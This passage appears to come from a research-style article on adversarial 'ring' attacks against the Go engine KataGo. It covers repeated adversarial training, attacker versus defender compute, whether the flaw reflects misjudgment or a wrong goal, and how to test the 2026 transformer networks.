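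The remaining gaps matter because attackers can adapt. An adversary needs only one kind of ring that works, and once it has found one, training does little to push it towards others. It therefore exposes a single gap, which the victim learns to close. Over the nine rounds, the researchers used 282 GPU-days on defence and 5,114 on attack, about 18 times as much. Closing a known gap takes less compute than finding the next one, but the attacker in these experiments always found one.

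Self-play games may end with the wrong result because neither side captures a doomed ring, and this could have slowed Wu's method. But it can't explain why the victim didn't learn a general rule in the nine rounds, where its opponent was an expert at capturing rings.

Neither experiment used examples that were both numerous and varied. Wu's positions were varied but made up a tiny share of the games, while the nine-round victim played many games against adversaries that each repeated one kind of attack. FAR AI's researchers think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work, if someone can find a more efficient way to produce them. They also suggest training against a population of different players, or letting the engine keep learning while the attacker does.

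### What does the partial repair imply about the cause?

Wu changed the starting positions of some games but kept KataGo's training objective the same. KataGo's evaluations of familiar rings still improved, and the activation comparisons suggest that the retrained network responds to a closed ring much as the old one did to a broken ring. We would expect these results if KataGo's goal had always been to win and it had been misjudging the rings.

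A wrong goal could produce a similar record. Suppose self-play had left KataGo with a habit of neglecting rings, which almost never made it lose. In adversarial training the habit would lead to losses, so training would weaken it for the kinds of ring in those games. It might survive for other kinds, just as a misjudgment might. The piecemeal improvement is therefore only weak evidence for either explanation.

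The details favour misjudgment somewhat more. A general preference about rings shouldn't depend much on whether the stones inside form a diamond or contain a ko, but a patchy method of judging life and death could easily depend on such details. More search also still helps the repaired networks. As search increased from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, the continuous adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 27% and the big adversary's from 75% to 56%. However, win rates are less direct evidence than tests on fixed positions.

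Wu's contrasting examples suggest a better test of whether KataGo has learned to judge rings. If it has, its estimates should be right for both the living and the dying version of the same ring. If it has only learned to avoid rings or to defend them on sight, it should rate the living ones too low and waste moves on them. The published win rates can't distinguish these possibilities, because KataGo would also beat the adversary if it defended rings needlessly.

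### The state of the weakness in 2026

The newest official KataGo network with a published attack dates from May 2024. That month, the project also began releasing a larger and stronger series of convolutional networks, but FAR AI's researchers did not attack these because their software could not run them without extra work. KataGo moved to transformers in July and August 2026.

There appears to be no published test of the ring attack on these transformers. KataGo has collected about 2.8 times as much training data since the first ring positions were added as it had by May 2024, according to the data counts on its training site. If those positions are still in use, the new networks have trained much more on rings, but it is unknown whether this has closed the gaps. FAR AI's transformer was vulnerable, but it was weaker and was trained without ring positions.

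In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said during a livestream that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by "playing dumb". *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that he described making messy moves that the engine follows until it collapses, and said the method works even when the engine gets nine extra stones. He added that people first used a very weak program against a strong one, then found that humans could do the same.

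This sounds like the ring trick, and Pelrine had already won with a nine-stone handicap against a KataGo bot from before the repair. But the article doesn't mention rings or name a current engine, and much of it is about AlphaGo, which beat Ke in 2017. He may have meant the older results, so his remarks are poor evidence about the 2026 networks.

Running the existing adversaries against the new transformers would be a useful first test, but the result would be very informative only if the adversaries won. Each repaired network resisted the attacks it had trained on, then lost to an adversary that had time to adapt. A convincing test would retrain an adversary against the transformer itself. Judging by earlier efforts, that might take 300 to 1,200 GPU-days, plus the work of adapting the software.

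Researchers can also test for the misjudgment without an adversary, which takes less computing. In one 11-by-11 position with a hand-built ring, Black was winning, but FAR AI's transformer gave White a 79.9% chance on average. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. Anyone with a home computer could try similar pairs on KataGo's current networks, using larger boards and several kinds of ring. A big gap between the estimates for two equivalent positions would show that the misjudgment persists, though a few correct answers wouldn't rule out similar misjudgments.
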